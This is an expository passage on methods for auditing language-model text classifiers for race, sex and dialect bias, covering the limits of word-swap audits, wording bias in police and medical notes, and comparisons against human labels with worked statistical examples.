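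Suppose officers write notes about 200 homeless people. Some notes state the homelessness plainly ("no fixed abode") and others only imply it ("at a friend's since Tuesday, bags in the hall"). A classifier flags 95% of the plain notes and 50% of the indirect ones, whatever the person's sex.

| | Notes about women | Notes about men |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 40 | 80 |
| Indirect wording | 60 | 20 |
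| Flags, original notes | 68 | 86 |
| Flags after swapping the sex | 68 | 86 |
| Missed cases | 32% | 14% |

Swapping the sex in a note changes no labels, so the average marginal effect and the flip rate are both zero. Yet the classifier misses more than twice as many homeless women as homeless men. Women are half of the homeless people in these notes but only 44% of those flagged.

Speakers' dialect can matter as much as officers' writing. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models tweets in African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the people who wrote them. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant from a single such text, and they convicted in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with Standard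 American English. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. An audit that changed "White" to "Black" could therefore have missed the difference in how the models treated the two dialects.

A forced verdict on a defendant known only from a tweet is far from any real task, and the newest model tested was GPT-4. Later work has found effects in the same direction in ordinary labelling. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on yes-or-no questions about short texts. On average, the models labelled people with Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with White names. African American English lowered the share labelled hireable by 30.5 points and raised the share of messages labelled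 angry by 15.3 points.

The dialect results come from only 15 introductions and 20 messages, each written in both dialects. But Törnberg treated each pair of texts as one case, and the hireability gap was still significant in 14 of the 19 models after correction for multiple tests. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that the models slightly favour Black applicants. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports dialect bias in housing judgements that also affects Nigerian varieties of English.

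### Bias already in the note

Officers may describe the same behaviour differently depending on the person's race or sex. The audit keeps the same description in every version of the text, so it can't detect how those differences in wording affect the labels.

The best evidence of such differences comes from medicine. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* lists phrases that suggest the doctor doesn't believe the patient, such as "he insists" and "he claims". It also counts quoting a patient's African American English as stereotyping. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* examined 54,936 hospital admission notes and found that those about Black patients were significantly more likely than those about White patients to cast doubt on the patient's account. *Negative Patient Descriptors* reports that Black patients had 2.54 times the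 odds of a negative description in their notes, after adjustment for their health and social characteristics.

Police notes may have the same problem, but there is less evidence. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) includes a contributor's warning that nobody knows how common such differences are in police reports and that assuming there are none would be risky.

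Suppose officers write "claims to be diabetic" instead of "is diabetic" in 30% of notes about unsteady Black people and 10% of notes about unsteady White people. If "claims" raises the chance of an alcohol flag by 20 percentage points, the flag rate will be 4 points higher for Black people. The audit would show no effect of race, because it changes the race in each note but not the verb.

Human labels don't solve this problem. A person who reads "claims to be diabetic" may also suspect drinking, in which case the model and the human agree and the error rates look equal. The auditor needs information from outside the note, such as body-camera footage or a medical record. Other police data may not be good enough. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* analysed UK logs in which control room staff had marked 358 incidents as involving mental ill health. The paper reports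 that its model found no evidence of mental ill health in 121 of those logs, and found strong evidence in 220 logs that staff had not marked.

Biased wording can also distort research on the police. *Are Police Biased?* adds the text of more than a million police stops to regressions of stop outcomes, and this substantially changes the conclusions about bias by race and sex. The text includes details that ordinary data lack. But if officers describe Black people as more threatening, controlling for the description would remove part of the bias the researchers want to measure.

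A note can also reveal the person's original race after the auditor has changed the label. For example, a note about a "White male" who "speaks Cape Verdean Creole" contains conflicting cues about race, which may weaken the measured effect. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of charging decisions made without knowledge of race, includes a prompt for scoring whether the accused person in a police report is White, based only on nationality and ancestry. The score is 50/50 if the report gives no indication. An auditor could run a similar prompt on the base texts and set aside those with a clear answer.

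### Effects that cancel out

An average effect of zero can hide effects in opposite directions. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models on emergency calls that either described the suspect as a Black man or gave no racial description. Three of the five scenarios showed no overall effect. In the fourth, five models rated the English-language call more urgent when the caller mentioned a Black man, and none rated it less urgent. In the fifth, seven models rated it less urgent. Averaging the scenarios would have hidden much of this difference. Part of each effect may be a mention effect, meaning a response to any mention of race.

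An auditor can look for hidden effects by splitting the repeated runs of each text into two halves and calculating the paired difference separately in each. For text j, call the two results dⱼ⁽¹⁾ and dⱼ⁽²⁾. Then

average squared effect ≈ (1/n) Σ dⱼ⁽¹⁾ × dⱼ⁽²⁾.

If the cue has no effect on a text, the two results contain only independent random errors, so their product averages zero. If the cue raises or lowers the flag probability by 6 percentage points, both results tend to have the same sign and their product averages 36. If "Black" adds 6 points in half of the texts and subtracts 6 in the other half, the average signed effect is zero, but the average squared effect is 36, and its square root gives the typical size of 6 points.

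This check needs many runs. With 100 texts and an average label variance of 0.05, the estimate of 36 would have a standard error of about 23 with ten runs per version and about 8 with forty. The auditor should repeat the calculation with a matched paraphrase as a control.

### Texts unlike those in use

Each narrative in the Boston audit had a single subject, but many real incidents involve several people. If a note describes a couple arguing beside empty bottles, a model might attribute the drinking to the man but not the woman. An audit of notes about one person can't reveal this. The audit sample was also enriched with narratives involving the four vulnerabilities, which changes the size of the average effect.

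Text length can also create a gap between groups. The UK incident logs had a median length of 181 words, more than twice that of the Boston narratives, and the longest had 5,273. The UK researchers split logs of more than 400 words into segments and gave each incident the strongest label any of its segments received. They suspect this makes long logs more likely to be labeled positive, but they could not test it.

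Suppose each segment independently has a 5% chance of a false flag. An incident with one segment then has a 5% chance of being falsely flagged, and an incident with three has a 14% chance. Suppose also that half of the incidents involving one group have three segments, compared with a tenth of those involving another, and that the rest have one. The false flag rates per incident will then be 9.6% and 5.9%, even though an audit of single segments would find no difference between the groups.

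An audit's result can also depend on whether the model judges texts separately or side by side. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*) found that judging tweets one at a time can understate the bias that appears when a model compares two dialects directly. Training the models to treat matched tweets alike reduced the average gap for some traits when the models judged tweets separately, but did not do so consistently in direct comparisons. An audit of single notes is therefore the wrong test for a police force that plans to rank cases against one another.

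### Human labels and error rates by group

The complementary check is to have people label a random sample of the texts the model is used on, and then compare the model's errors between groups. The two basic measures are the share of true cases the model misses and the share of non-cases it flags. Unlike a word swap, this check includes the effects of differences in wording, topic and length between the groups' texts.

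Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, show why it matters. They studied 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts discussed their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, and the researchers compared these codes with labels from ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2. For each of 19 codes, they regressed the model's errors on the parent's characteristics, including refugee status, sex and education:

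error = α + γ₁ × refugee + γ₂ × female + … + random variation.

If the errors are unrelated to these characteristics, every γ is zero. The researchers checked this with a joint F-test. The language models failed the test for many of the codes, while small models the researchers trained on the sociologists' codes failed it for only one.

These errors could change a study's conclusions. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child. In ChatGPT's coding, the estimated difference had the opposite sign and was not significant. Parents also appeared to have lower ambitions for sons in ChatGPT's coding, but the sociologists' coding did not support this. Refugees may have talked about education in ways that the models misclassified, so these errors could occur even if the word "refugee" did not affect the labels.

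The models are old, the interviews were machine-translated, and the codes were subtle, so current models may do better on simpler tasks. Ashwin and colleagues nevertheless reached the same conclusion in the journal version of their paper, published online in 2025. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. It reports 21 tests on three datasets, with no significant difference in error rates between groups after a Bonferroni correction. However, the tests grouped the people who labelled the texts, not the people the texts described.

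Relins and colleagues compared their models with human labels for 500 Boston narratives, but neither they nor the UK study reported errors by race or sex. The UK study's corrections show what can go wrong without that breakdown. Its model flagged evidence of homelessness in 9.7% of incidents, but the figure fell to 2.9% after the researchers corrected for errors found by a human reviewer. Many false flags came from logs that mentioned a hotel, a hospital or a missing person.

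Suppose that 20 of 100 flags about women are correct, compared with 40 of 100 about men, because women's logs mention hospitals more often. A single correction would keep 30% of the flags in each group and give estimates of 30 homeless women and 30 homeless men, when the true numbers are 20 and 40.

Missed cases are harder to measure because they lie among the many notes that the model did not flag. For each group,

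missed share = (unflagged notes × share wrongly unflagged) / (correct flags + unflagged notes × share wrongly unflagged).

In the UK study, the reviewer found no missed homelessness in 171 segments that the model had labelled as having no evidence of it. Even if those segments were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as 1.7%, which would mean about 47 missed cases among the 2,687 incidents without a flag. Those cases would make up about a third of the total when added to the 87 incidents that remained after correction. The reviewer also judged each segment against the model's label, which may have encouraged agreement.

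Comparing groups takes far more labels. If the model misses 20% of true cases in one group and 30% in another, an auditor needs about 290 true cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2.9% of notes involve homelessness, the auditor must label about 10,000 random notes per group. An alternative design needs fewer labels: people label more of the notes on which the model's runs disagreed, and the auditor weights the results to represent the full set of records. The sample still needs some notes from every part of the records, including those the model never flagged.

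Törnberg warns that comparing a model with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal the biases in that study. This is a good reason to also use word swaps, which can detect an effect of 2 or 3 points with a few hundred texts. Human labels remain useful because they can reveal a large gap that no word swap would show.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on HateCheck, a public set of sentences labelled as hateful or not hateful. HateCheck has 421 sentence templates that appear in identical form for seven groups, and others that appear for only some groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences) above 95%. But one, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about the other groups.

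The models also appeared to flag harmless sentences more often for some groups than for others. Most of that difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared only identical templates. That part came from slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, which the test set includes only for certain groups. Unlike the gap for women, which was an effect of the cue, the gap in false flags therefore came mainly from the choice of sentences. Such a gap can still harm people if the same sentences are common in real use, but it needs a different remedy.

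### Can an auditor change a person's race?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the idea behind such swaps. They argue that race cannot be detached from a person while everything else stays the same, because it consists partly of social facts, such as how institutions treat people and what others assume about them. For example, if a note describes a Black man whom officers questioned for sitting on a doorstep, changing "Black" to "White" does not show what would have happened to a White man, since officers might never have questioned him.

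The usual reply is that the audit is meant to measure only the effect of the words, which an auditor can replace. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that swapping a description does not show what would have happened to a person of another race. Tonneau and colleagues likewise describe race and gender as social constructs, and study features that people may perceive as signs of them.

This reply works, but an auditor who claims only to measure the effect of a word can't cite a null result as proof that the system treats Black people fairly. The objection also shows that deciding what to hold fixed is partly a moral decision. An auditor who keeps the neighbourhood fixed, for example, may leave out one of the main ways race affects policing.

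One response is to compare texts with different degrees of control. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets paired with translations into Standard American English, as well as 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, which also differed in topic. The paired tweets isolate the effect of dialect, while the unpaired ones are closer to the text a model would process in practice. The two sets gave broadly consistent results. A difference between them would have shown how much the results depended on topic.

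### When a label may depend on sex or race

Some labels should change when the person's race or sex changes. If the category is "racially motivated attack", the races of the attacker and the victim are part of the evidence. A label for possible pregnancy complications can legitimately depend on sex. Bellibatlu and colleagues handle such cases by listing, before the audit, which differences are clinically defensible and in which direction. The health questions that Tonneau and colleagues used avoid the problem, because a physician had confirmed that the right advice did not depend on the patient's demographics.

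The written definition is the best guide to which differences between groups are justified. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. That definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but does not mention immigrants. One model then began to miss hateful statements about immigrants, which is at least consistent with the definition. The gap for women remained, which is inconsistent with the definition because it lists sex.

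A prior difference in how common a problem is between groups is a weaker justification for labelling them differently. Suppose that 3% of men and 1% of women in police notes are homeless, and that a note contains evidence 50 times more likely to appear if the person is homeless. By Bayes' rule, the probability of homelessness is 61% for a man and 34% for a woman. A classifier that flags anyone above 50% would flag all the men with such notes and none of the women. This minimises wrong labels, but it would badly distort a comparison of homelessness between men and women, because the counts would exaggerate the difference that the classifier had assumed.

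No definition in the Boston codebook justifies requiring stronger evidence for one sex or race than for another, so the audit was right to use zero as the target for the cue's effect.
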